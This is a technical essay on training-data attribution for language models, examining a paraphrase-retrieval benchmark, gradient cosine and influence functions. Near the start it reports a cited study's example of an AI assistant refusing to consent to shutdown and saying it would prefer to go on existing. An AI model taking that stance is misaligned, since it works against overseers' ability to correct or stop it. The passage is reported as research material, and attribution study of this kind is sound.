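# Testing instance-based explanations by retrieval: can a method find the training example behind a paraphrased or generated text?

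## Explaining an output by training examples, and how retrieval tests the explanation

An instance-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning output by pointing to one or more of the model's training examples. Other kinds of explanation might point to words in the input or to components inside the model. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which a classifier labels a picture "cat" and the explanation is a similar training picture, also labelled "cat". To produce such an explanation, an attribution method scores each training example by how much it bears on the output, then selects the example, or the few examples, with the highest scores.

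For a language model the examples are passages of text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and wrote that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. They then searched part of the training text of a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for the passages with the most bearing on that reply. The top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply and hardly anything else. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, another about a coalition crisis in Israel. (The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, while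 the search used pretrained models, which is a loose end in the example.)

Such explanations can be used for debugging. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to find errors in datasets. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, mislabelled a tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and ranked all the images by how strongly each one affected the model's error on that same image. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Results with language models are mixed. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a model had begun during its later training to comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Filtering out the flagged examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. In *Data filtering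 works a lot worse than you would expect*, a similar attempt on another model did not work as hoped.

Auditors want provenance, which is a slightly different goal. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) consider someone who needs to find the document behind a particular statement, for a copyright audit or an inquiry into misinformation. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) add two more uses, fair compensation for data and the diagnosis of bias. When payment or blame depends on an attribution ranking, errors in the ranking do harm. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn of unfair payments and of blame for data that had little to do with the output. It is therefore important to check whether an attribution method works, but doing so is harder than it sounds.

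### Loss, gradients and two ways to compare them

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss on a text measures how badly these probabilities fit the tokens that actually come next. If the model gave the actual token probability *p*, the loss at that position is −log *p*: about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. For a document *z* with *T* tokens, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the usual average:

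$$L(z,\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it.

Training lowers the loss by making many small adjustments to the parameters. The loss gradient for an example *z*, written ∇L(z), is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on *z* changes as that parameter increases. A training step on *z* moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, so the gradient describes how one more step on *z* would change the model. The gradient is also very large. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), whose retrieval benchmark is the main example below, uses a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and a single gradient takes up about 4.7 GB.

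To compare two gradients *a* and *b*, attribution methods use the dot product or the cosine:

$$a\cdot b=\sum_i a_i b_i \qquad\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where ‖a‖, the length of *a*, is the square root of *a·a*. The dot product grows with the length of both vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. The cosine depends on direction alone and runs from −1 to 1. This can reverse a ranking. Take a toy model with two parameters and a query whose gradient is (1, 2). Candidate A has the gradient (2, 4) and candidate B has (10, 5). The dot products are 10 and 20, which puts B first; the cosines are 1 and 0.8, which puts A first.

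### Influence, and three scores that estimate it

Influence concerns what would have happened otherwise. Koh and Liang start from a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if a given training example had been absent? Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except *z*. The leave-one-out influence of *z* on a query *q* is then

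$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the model predicts the query worse without *z*, so *z* had helped.

Garima and colleagues approach the matter by following training as it happens. In plain gradient descent, one step on *z* changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on *q* changes by roughly the dot product of ∇L(q) with that movement, so it falls by about

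$$\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

A positive dot product thus means that a step on *z* lowers the loss on the query and a negative one that it raises it, the reading that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also gives. The method, TracIn, adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

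The sum approximates how much the steps that used *z* reduced the query's loss in total. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step correlated at 0.978. This supports the approximation for a single step, but gives less support for using it over a long run with few checkpoints. Many studies simplify further by computing one dot product at the final parameters, which leaves out the history of training.

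Gradient cosine is the same comparison with the lengths divided out:

$$\text{GradCos}(z,q)=\frac{\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)}{\lVert\nabla L(q)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert}$$

For a fixed query, cosine similarity between gradients ranks candidates by how much a small step of fixed length against each candidate's gradient would lower the query's loss. Hinterleitner and colleagues prefer it because gradient lengths vary between examples, and one very long gradient could otherwise dominate the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues, who normalise their scores in the same way, think dividing by length favours very short texts. In their tests, 22% of the top results for factual queries were verbless fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

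The influence function aims directly at the leave-one-out effect:

$$\text{IF}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples, and more weight to directions in which it would raise that loss only slightly. Koh and Liang call this effect the other examples' "resistance". The score divided by the number of training examples approximates how much the query's loss changes when *z* is removed. (Their formula has a minus sign because it describes giving *z* more weight instead of removing it.) Replacing *H* with the identity matrix gives the plain gradient dot product.

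The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. Large neural networks satisfy neither assumption, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks the influence function poorly matches the counterfactual that motivated it. Computing the exact inverse is also infeasible at this scale, because with 1.2 billion parameters *H* has more than 10<sup>18</sup> entries. Practical methods approximate it, as EK-FAC does in the shutdown example above.

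### Scores that make no use of gradients

BM25 is a standard search formula that ignores word order. It scores a candidate higher when it contains more of the query's words, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. In a question about brain cells, "brain" counts for much more than "can". The formula doesn't use the model under study, so BM25 would return the same ranking for a model that had never trained on any of the candidates.

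Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning more than by wording. A text model turns each text into a vector, called its embedding, so that texts with similar content have vectors close together. The method then ranks candidates by how close their vectors are to the query's. The text model is usually separate from the model under study, though some versions take the vectors from the studied model's internal states. This kind of search is sometimes called training data attribution, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which states explicitly that it does not estimate the effect of removing a training example.

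These methods tend to pick out different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods based on gradients, internal states, embeddings or word overlap. They found low agreement between the different families, though the amount varied by task. The examples offered as an explanation therefore depend largely on the method chosen.

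### From retraining to retrieval

The direct way to check an explanation is to delete the training example that the method ranks first, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. This is impractical for a large model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which uses a training corpus of 365 million passages, notes that even one pretraining run is expensive. Retraining once per example would also not be enough, because two runs on identical data differ by chance. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out check of just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by today's standards, repeated with 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example removed, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

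Even with unlimited computing power, the leave-one-out effect can understate the importance of near-duplicate text. If the training data contain two near-identical copies of a passage, deleting either one is likely to change nothing, as Garima and colleagues note, although the two together may matter a great deal.

Some researchers train a model on invented material so that the right answer is known, though this requires some extra training. Yu and colleagues fine-tune a model on invented facts, so the documents stating a fact are its only possible source. Li and colleagues do something similar with 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles.

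A retrieval test like the one Hinterleitner and colleagues use requires no training. The experimenter takes an example from the model's existing training data and has another model reword it. The reworded text becomes the query, and the original example, called the source, is the right answer. The attribution method then ranks the source along with some other training examples, called distractors. This requires computing only a gradient for the query and one for each candidate. The test assumes that training on a paraphrase would adjust the model much as training on the original does.

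In the paper's first example, the training data contain the question "Can brain cells move?" with an answer that begins "The question is relatively broad". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reworded both, so the question became "Are brain cells capable of moving?" and the answer now began "The inquiry is quite extensive". The four distractors in the table are made up for illustration.

| Role | Prompt | Reworded? |
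|---|---|---|
| Query | Are brain cells capable of moving? | yes |
| Candidate: the source | Can brain cells move? | no |
| Candidate: distractor | How do brain cells store memories? | no |
| Candidate: distractor | Why do skin cells renew themselves so quickly? | no |
| Candidate: distractor | Are some people capable of moving their ears? | no |
| Candidate: distractor | Can the brain feel pain? | no |

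The loss for each of the six texts also uses that text's answer. Testing gradient cosine means computing the six loss gradients, then the cosine between the query's gradient and each of the other five. The method passes on this query if "Can brain cells move?" gets the highest value. If the question about memories comes first, the method fails, even if a reader would find that choice sensible. Retrieval accuracy is the share of queries on which the method passes. The test of BM25 uses the same six texts but counts shared words instead of comparing gradients.

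Only the query is rewritten; the candidates are all training examples in their original form. In a harder version of the test, the model under study writes a new answer to the reworded question, and the query consists of that question and answer. The candidates are still the original training examples, and the source is still the one about brain cells.

### Resemblance, factual support and influence

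Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A reader who asks where this came from may mean any of three things. The training text that most resembles the sentence could be "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which has the same form but states a different fact. The text that contains the fact could be a long travel article that mentions the French capital in passing. The texts that caused the model to write "Paris" might be thousands of sentences about Paris that don't involve capitals.

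Li and colleagues use what they call anti-documents to distinguish factual support from resemblance. They take an article and delete or alter the facts that answer a question, while keeping the topic, names, style and much of the wording. A method that ranks articles by topic should rank the altered one highly, even though it no longer supports the answer.

Factual support and influence come apart as well. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) has a pair of terms for this: an attribution is corroborative if the source supports the claim, and contributive if the output would have been different without the source. Chang and colleagues measured something close to both. BM25 was better than their gradient method, TrackStar, at finding passages that state a fact. TrackStar was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the right answer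 when the model takes one more training step on them. (They keep the word "attribution" for factual support alone, which invites confusion, since most of the field uses it for any score of this kind.)

Sindlinger and colleagues studied facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence for each query, only 19% contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Estimation error could explain some of that gap. But they also retrained the model without the sentences that linked the two names, and without many that mentioned only the rarer one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could still answer most of what it could before. Their filters may have missed some phrasings of a fact, so the model could depend on such sentences more than this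 drop suggests. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that the model learned to produce a fact from a sentence that states it.

In the brain-cell test, the query is a rewording of the source, so the two resemble each other and have the same content. The source's influence on the model is inferred from that relationship, since nobody has retrained the model without the source.

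## Why a paraphrase should lead back to its original

Hinterleitner and colleagues justify that inference with a short argument. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The loss gradient of an example describes how a training step on that example would change the model.
2. A paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as its original.
3. The original should therefore rank as the most influential candidate for the paraphrase.
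4. A representation that cannot rank the original above closely related alternatives therefore cannot give reliable influence rankings.

A "representation" here is the vector used for the gradient, which can be all 1.2 billion entries, the entries from a few layers, or a compressed version. The paper aims to compare these representations, and it calls success at the retrieval task a "testable necessary condition" for a good one.

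If every reliable method passes this test, then a method that fails is unreliable. A method that passes may still be unreliable, because it can pass for other reasons. BM25, for instance, can match a reworded text to its original through the words they still share, without using the model at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that an explanation method that scores parts of the input can pass the standard sanity checks and still be uninformative for downstream tasks.

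A failed query shows that a method is unreliable only if the earlier steps of the argument hold. When a method ranks the original second, the reason may instead be that this paraphrase doesn't change the model as its original does, or that the original isn't the most influential candidate. The argument also concerns one query at a time, while a benchmark reports the share of queries passed. It doesn't establish what share a reliable method must reach, or give a reason to think that a method scoring 99% explains outputs better than one scoring 97%.

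### Minimal requirements for explaining a classifier

Hanawa and colleagues had already tested similarity-based explanations in a related way in 2020. They proposed three "minimal requirement" tests for classifiers and advised against using any method that failed one.

The model randomization test runs an attribution method on a trained model and on a copy with random weights. The method ranks all the training examples for the same input, once with each model. A method that ignores the model would produce the same ranking twice, so a method passes if the two rankings are nearly unrelated (a rank correlation close to zero). The test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which applied it to explanations that highlight parts of an image.

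The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class the model predicted for the input. A method that fails this test produces explanations such as "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog".

The identical subclass test is stricter. The experimenters randomly sort the original classes into two new classes, A and B, and train a model on only those two labels. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs are both in class A, the top-ranked example for a picture of a cat must be a cat, not a frog.

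Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements, using logistic regression and neural networks. Some of their average success rates were:

| Score | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
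| Influence function with lengths divided out | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine between the raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The influence function did worse on both class tests than a plain comparison of the inputs, which uses no model. This was because a few training examples had very long gradients, and the influence function and the dot product kept selecting them whatever the class of the query. Dividing out the vector lengths more than doubled the influence function's success rate on both tests.

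These are early results on classifiers, whose output is a single label, so they are weak evidence about a language model that writes several hundred tokens. Hanawa and colleagues designed the two class tests to check plausibility, meaning whether a user would find the explanation convincing, and used the randomization test to check faithfulness to the model. They reasonably worry that users who are shown a dog as the reason for "cat" will stop trusting a model that is working properly. But a score of 0.372 doesn't show that the influence function estimates influence badly, because a picture of a dog could well have had a large effect on how the model classifies a particular cat.

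The paraphrase test is much like the identical subclass test, with each subclass reduced to one training example and its rewording. Hinterleitner and colleagues add a reason for requiring a paraphrase to lead back to its original, and this reason concerns influence instead of plausibility. Their benchmark has no counterpart to the randomization test, and this omission matters.

### Does rewording preserve the gradient?

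By definition, a gradient describes one small step of plain gradient descent. Real training differs in two ways. First, optimizers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's change using a running record of earlier gradients, so the step points in a somewhat different direction. Second, a gradient computed on the finished model describes one further step from there, not the steps that training took on the example when the parameters were different. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) therefore compares gradient-based scores with the effect of training the finished model further. The retrieval test is likewise best read as a test of what another step would do.

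There is some direct evidence that a paraphrase changes the model much as its original does. In the master's thesis behind the paper, Hinterleitner compared the gradients of 25 paraphrases with those of the 25 originals and found markedly higher dot products for the matching pairs. For the brain-cell question, the thesis reports a dot product of 2.13 between the paraphrase's gradient and the original's in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. With one of the other candidates, the dot product is −0.08. The full benchmark is consistent with this, with a retrieval accuracy of 0.993 for paraphrased queries.

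It is less clear why the gradients agree. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) give reasons to suspect that form matters more than meaning. They rewrote five question-answering benchmarks, covering subjects from trivia to school mathematics and code, in seven answer formats each, such as true/false, a choice among four letters, or a structured data record. This gave 35 datasets, so two datasets could share a task without a format or a format without a task. They computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosines between datasets, correcting for how noisy the gradients were within each one.

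The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for datasets with different tasks but the same kind of answer format, and near 0.0 for datasets with the same task but different kinds of format, no higher than for datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held in eight models from four families. Kim and colleagues left out the parameters tied directly to the vocabulary, so shared answer words such as "True" can't have produced the pattern through those parameters.

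This doesn't refute the claim about paraphrases. The averages cover all pairs of examples from two datasets, and most of those pairs involve different questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens when one question changes format. The answers were also mostly very short, while the typical answer in Hinterleitner's data is several hundred tokens long. But the result does suggest that the claim is safest when a paraphrase keeps the form of the original. GPT-4o-mini's rewording of the brain-cell answer mostly keeps it, since it is still a long piece of prose with the same order of points and the same citations in brackets. If a paraphraser turned that answer into a list or a single sentence, its gradient might change a lot even though the meaning stayed the same.

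Format can also make the test too easy. If the source were a poem and the four distractors were technical explanations, a method that detects only format would pass. Format helps little when all five candidates are explanations of similar length, so the method has to use wording or content to find the source.

### When the original comes second

Suppose that the paraphrase does have nearly the same gradient as its original. It still doesn't follow that the original is the most influential candidate. Take a model with two parameters and these gradients:

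| Text | Gradient | Cosine with query | Dot product with query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0.2) | | |
| Original | (1, 0) | 0.98 | 1 |
| Distractor | (3, 3) | 0.83 | 3.6 |

Cosine similarity ranks the original first, but the dot product ranks the distractor first. With a step size of 0.01, a training step on the original would lower the query's loss by about 0.01 (the step size times the dot product), and a step on the distractor would lower it by about 0.036. If influence means the effect of a training step, the distractor is more influential and a method that ranks it first is right, but the retrieval test counts that ranking as a failure.

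An exact copy of the query in the candidate set would do hardly any better. Its dot product with the query would be 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, still well below 3.6. So even a perfect paraphrase doesn't guarantee that the original ranks first when the score is a dot product. It nearly does with the cosine, because identical gradients have a cosine of 1, the maximum.

This leaves a gap in the argument. Hinterleitner and colleagues motivate the test with TracIn and influence functions, which both use gradient lengths, but they score candidates by cosine, which discards them to keep very long gradients from dominating. Hanawa and colleagues did see such gradients dominate, and Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing*, found something similar in a model that works out the grammatical links in a sentence by comparing them with links in its training data. A small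 number of training examples, which they call "hubs", kept appearing as nearest neighbours and did great damage to the plausibility of the explanations. Normalising the vectors made hubs less common. (The vectors there were learned representations and not gradients, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Hubs are a good reason to prefer the cosine if an explanation should be specific to one output. They are a weaker reason to think that the cosine measures influence better, since an example with a very long gradient may really affect the model's behaviour on almost everything. Ranking the original second is an error if the purpose is to trace a passage to its origin, but not necessarily if it is to find the training example that most affected the output, which may not be the original. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the aim of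 attribution as "causal influence rather than lexical similarity". To show that a method had got the influence wrong, an experimenter would have to train the model a little on each candidate, or retrain without it, and measure how the model's behaviour on the query changes.

Near-duplicates cause problems even for the cosine. If we add a third candidate to the example, a lightly edited copy of the original with gradient (1, 0.1), its cosine with the query is 0.995, higher than the original's 0.98. The method then fails despite finding the right content, because the benchmark accepts only one answer. Yu and colleagues found that redundant documents consistently lowered attribution performance in their tests with invented facts. A benchmark can avoid these unfair failures by removing near-duplicates from the candidates or by counting any of them as correct.

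The original is also hard to retrieve when the model has already learned it well. The gradient at each position depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the token that comes next. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, the gap is small and the position adds little to the gradient. Suppose that training has shrunk the original's gradient in the example from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0). Its dot product with the query falls from 1 to 0.01, so a distractor with a gradient of ordinary length will easily outrank it. The dot product may be small at the end of training because the original had a large effect earlier.

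The cosine in this example stays at 0.98, which is an advantage, but in a large model the direction may change as well. The remaining gradient comes mostly from tokens that the model still predicts badly, and these may not correspond to the hard tokens in the paraphrase. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) reports that both overfitting and underfitting alter the accuracy of influence scores, and proposes a correction that uses the parameters saved after each pass through the data. TracIn's sum over checkpoints can also recover some of what the final gradient has lost.

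### Would a model that never trained on the source also pass?

None of the argument's four steps depends on the model having trained on the original, although Hinterleitner states the assumption in the thesis for a model that has. A training step on any text would change the model in some way, and a step on a paraphrase of it would presumably change the model similarly, whether or not either text was in the training data. So if the argument is sound, it should hold just as well for a model that trained on neither.

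This problem is more serious than duplicates or gradient lengths because it affects what a successful retrieval means. An instance-based explanation is supposed to describe what a particular model learned from particular data. If similar texts have similar gradients in any network, a method could pass the retrieval test just by detecting that similarity.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect this. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine splits into two factors:

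$$\text{GradCos}(z,z') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the inputs, and *r* is the residual, meaning the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose an untrained classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. The residual of any "cat" example is then −0.9 for cat and 0.1 for every other class, so cos(*r*, *r′*) is 1 for two cats and −1/9 for a cat and a dog. If all the inputs have positive cosines with each other, as images with non-negative pixel values typically do, every example with the query's label outranks every example without it. The untrained classifier would therefore pass the identical class test on every query.

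Gradient cosine's score of 0.996 is partly due to the labels in its formula, which give it much of the answer. But the labels can't account for everything, because Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor alone did no better than chance on the identical subclass test, where gradient cosine scored 0.753.

Something similar happens in the output layer of a language model, where the "label" at each position is the next token. The dot product between two texts' gradients for that layer is a sum over all pairs of positions, one from each text:

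$$\frac{1}{T\,T'}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} (r_s\cdot r'_t)\,(h_s\cdot h'_t)$$

*T* and *T′* are the lengths of the two texts, and *h* is the model's internal vector at a position. In an untrained model that gives all *V* tokens equal probability, *r·r′* is 1 − 1/*V* when the two next tokens are the same and −1/*V* when they differ. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, those values are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the sum is roughly a count of matching tokens, weighted by how similar the internal vectors are. The paraphrase of the brain-cell answer keeps "oligodendrocytes", "myelin sheath" and the names and years of its citations, so it should match its original well even in an untrained model. This reasoning covers only one layer, and in the others the result depends on the random weights in ways that are harder to predict.

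There is also some experimental evidence for this worry. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed attribution scores on models that had not trained on the data in question. The scores remained informative on a range of tasks, even when the models were completely untrained. They present this as good news for anyone who can't afford to train a model first, but it is a warning for someone who wants to explain one particular model. Their tasks did not include finding the source of a paraphrase, so the result supports the worry but doesn't confirm it. Kim and colleagues also found that answer format already outweighed task in a model's gradients after 1 billion of its 4 trillion pretraining tokens.

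Gradient cosine passed the randomization test of Hanawa and colleagues, but a method can pass that test and still find every source with random weights, because the test compares whole rankings. Suppose a method ranks the source first with both a trained model and a random one, but orders the other thousand training examples in unrelated ways. The correlation between the two rankings would be close to zero, so the method would pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports a related problem with image explanations. Training a network on shuffled labels changed the explanations substantially, but the structure of the input remained clearly visible in some of them, and an analyst could have mistaken them for explanations of a properly trained network.

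An experimenter could settle the question by repeating the retrieval test, with the same queries, candidates and score, on a model that did not train on the sources. The easiest such model to obtain is one with random weights. If gradient cosine still found nearly every source, its success on paraphrases would not depend on training. If accuracy fell sharply, training would matter, although perhaps only because the model had learned English from it. Testing the model from before fine-tuning could help separate the effect of learning English from that of training on the sources, although its pretraining text may include some of the same web pages. The cleanest control is a model fine-tuned in the same way on everything except the sources, but this requires another training run. The drop in accuracy between the two fine-tuned models would show how much the score depends on having trained on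 the sources.

Such a drop would still need careful interpretation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail randomization tests for reasons other than ignoring the model. One well-known method for explaining images failed at first but passed when the experimenters kept the plus and minus signs of its scores.

A fair reply to the objection is that every candidate in the benchmark is known to be a training example, so the method only has to pick the one that matters most for the query, and textual similarity may be a good guide to that. If so, a high score from an untrained model would show that the retrieval score is no evidence either way about whether the method reflects what the model learned, but not that gradient cosine ranks influence badly.

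*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) includes an early control similar to this one. It compares rankings based on a fine-tuned classifier's representations with rankings from a general-purpose sentence model that was not fine-tuned, to see what fine-tuning contributes. Li and colleagues train each model on their invented articles for three passes before collecting its answers, and they consider the task attribution only because of this training. Scoring the same answers with a copy of the model that skipped those three passes would test that view.

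Hinterleitner and colleagues ran their benchmark only on the fine-tuned model. Computing the gradient comparisons for the paraphrased queries took about four hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and a run with random weights should take about as long.

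## Paraphrased queries

Hinterleitner and colleagues ran their benchmark on AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, a chat model that the chip maker AMD built on the open OLMo design from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose it because all of its training data is public. AMD trained the model on 1.3 trillion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on four collections of example prompts and answers. One of these collections includes LIMA, which has about a thousand carefully chosen prompts with detailed answers. Hinterleitner and colleagues dropped the few dialogues with more than one exchange, which left 988 prompt-answer pairs. The median prompt is 21 tokens long and the median answer is 369.

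Each of the 988 pairs serves once as the source, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewords the prompt and the answer in two separate requests. Both requests carry the same standing instruction, to reword the text "without altering the content" and to output nothing else.
2. The reworded prompt and answer go back together in the chat format that the model saw during fine-tuning. This pair is the query.
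3. The candidate set consists of the source and the four other LIMA examples that BM25 rates as most similar to the query.
4. The experimenters score the candidates by gradient cosine, using the model's parameters from the end of training. The query counts as a success if the source has the highest value.

Written as a formula, with *g* for the loss gradient, *q<sub>i</sub>* for the query made from source *s<sub>i</sub>*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* for its candidate set, retrieval accuracy is

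$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\cos\big(g(q_i),g(s_i)\big)>\max_{j\in C_i,\;j\neq i}\cos\big(g(q_i),g(s_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here *N* is 988, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tie counts as a failure.

Hinterleitner's thesis defines the loss as an average over the answer's tokens only. The prompt still affects the loss, because the model conditions on it when predicting each answer token. Two pairs with the same answer can therefore have quite different gradients if one prompt makes the answer easier to predict.

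Storing the gradients of all the sources and queries would take about 9.3 terabytes. The experimenters instead computed the dot products separately for each of the model's 113 weight matrices and kept only the results. Adding these up gives the cosine for the full gradient, and the dot products for one matrix give the cosine for that matrix alone. The experimenters could therefore run the same test on every component of the model with almost no extra computation.

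### How often the source came first

The full gradient retrieved the correct source for 981 of the 988 queries, an accuracy of 0.993. Random guessing among five candidates would give 0.2.

The single components did nearly as well. One of the 113 matrices is the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. The other 112 are in 16 layers of seven matrices each. Four of the seven belong to attention, which passes information between positions in the text, and three to the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 16 layers for each type.

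| Component | Accuracy on paraphrased queries |
|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 |
| Embedding | 0.993 |
| MLP, down projection | 0.993 |
| MLP, gate projection | 0.992 |
| MLP, up projection | 0.991 |
| Attention, output projection | 0.992 |
| Attention, value projection | 0.980 |
| Attention, query projection | 0.976 |
| Attention, key projection | 0.916 |

A single attention matrix holds about a third of one percent of the model's parameters, so most of the gradient is redundant for this task. Size explains little of the variation in accuracy, since the four kinds of attention matrix are equally large but their accuracies range from 0.916 to 0.992. The key projections have the lowest accuracy, reported as 0.916 in the paper and 0.906 in the thesis. Their accuracy drops sharply in the final layer, which lowers their average.

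The embedding's high score of 0.993 may depend heavily on the words that a paraphrase keeps from its original. This model uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to compute next-token probabilities. In the first role, a token's row gets a gradient only if that token occurs in the text, so the gradients of two texts can overlap there only in the rows of tokens they share. In the second role, matching next tokens increase the dot product of the gradients, even in an untrained model.

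### The seven failures

Hinterleitner looked at the seven queries that failed and found that four of them came from prompts containing instructions, such as requests for a translation. The thesis sets out one case in full:

| | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A request to translate into English a German passage that begins "Der Zug kommt in Frankfurt pünktlich an" | "The train arrives at Frankfurt on time", and so on |
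| Query | "The train arrives in Frankfurt on time", and so on | "The train reaches Frankfurt punctually", and so on |

GPT-4o-mini had translated the passage instead of rewording the request. The thesis suggests that this changed the mix of tokens and moved the query's gradient closer to the gradients of other English examples.

The paraphrase preserved the answer well, and the loss is computed only on the answer. But a training step on the source would teach the model to translate from German, while a step on the query would teach it to restate an English passage already in the prompt. The test assumes that a paraphrase changes the model in the same way as its original. That assumption is false for this pair, so the failure is not evidence against gradient cosine.

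The mistake happened because GPT-4o-mini received each text as a user message, where a chat model normally gets its instructions, and this one began with "translate into English". Putting the text between markers and telling the paraphraser to treat everything between them as text to paraphrase would probably prevent most such errors. Sending the prompt and the answer together might also help, since the answer would show that someone had already carried out the request.

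It is harder to say how many paraphrases were faulty. Hinterleitner and colleagues put the share at under 1%, but their analysis covers only the cases where retrieval failed. A faulty paraphrase that still led back to its source counted as a success, so they had no reason to check it.

There is some indirect evidence that this can happen. The paper's best selection of components scores 0.998 on these queries, which leaves only two failures, so it must have found the source for at least two of the four instruction prompts. If the paraphrases of those prompts were broken in the same way as the German one, part of the improvement over the full gradient comes from queries that no longer mean what their sources mean, and that part is a doubtful gain.

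The paraphrases therefore need checking before scoring. A reader could check a random sample, along with every prompt that contains an instruction about a piece of text, and drop the broken paraphrases for all methods. Dropping the four known cases after scoring would raise the full gradient's accuracy to 981 out of 984, or 0.997. This would bias the result in the method's favor, because any broken paraphrases among the successes would stay in.

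### Four degrees of rewriting

The LIMA benchmark uses only one strength of rewording, while *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) tried four. Its attribution method builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player gets the average of what they would add to every group they could join. Here the players are training examples and the payoff is the fall in the query's loss.

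Computing Shapley values by retraining on many subsets of the data is infeasible for a language model. In-Run Data Shapley divides the change in the query's loss at each training step among the examples in the batch, then sums each example's shares over the run. Its first-order version is TracIn computed at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. The second-order version adds a term for how the examples in a batch interact, so near-copies in the same batch split the credit. But the query has to exist before training starts, unless someone saves checkpoints and approximates the scores later.

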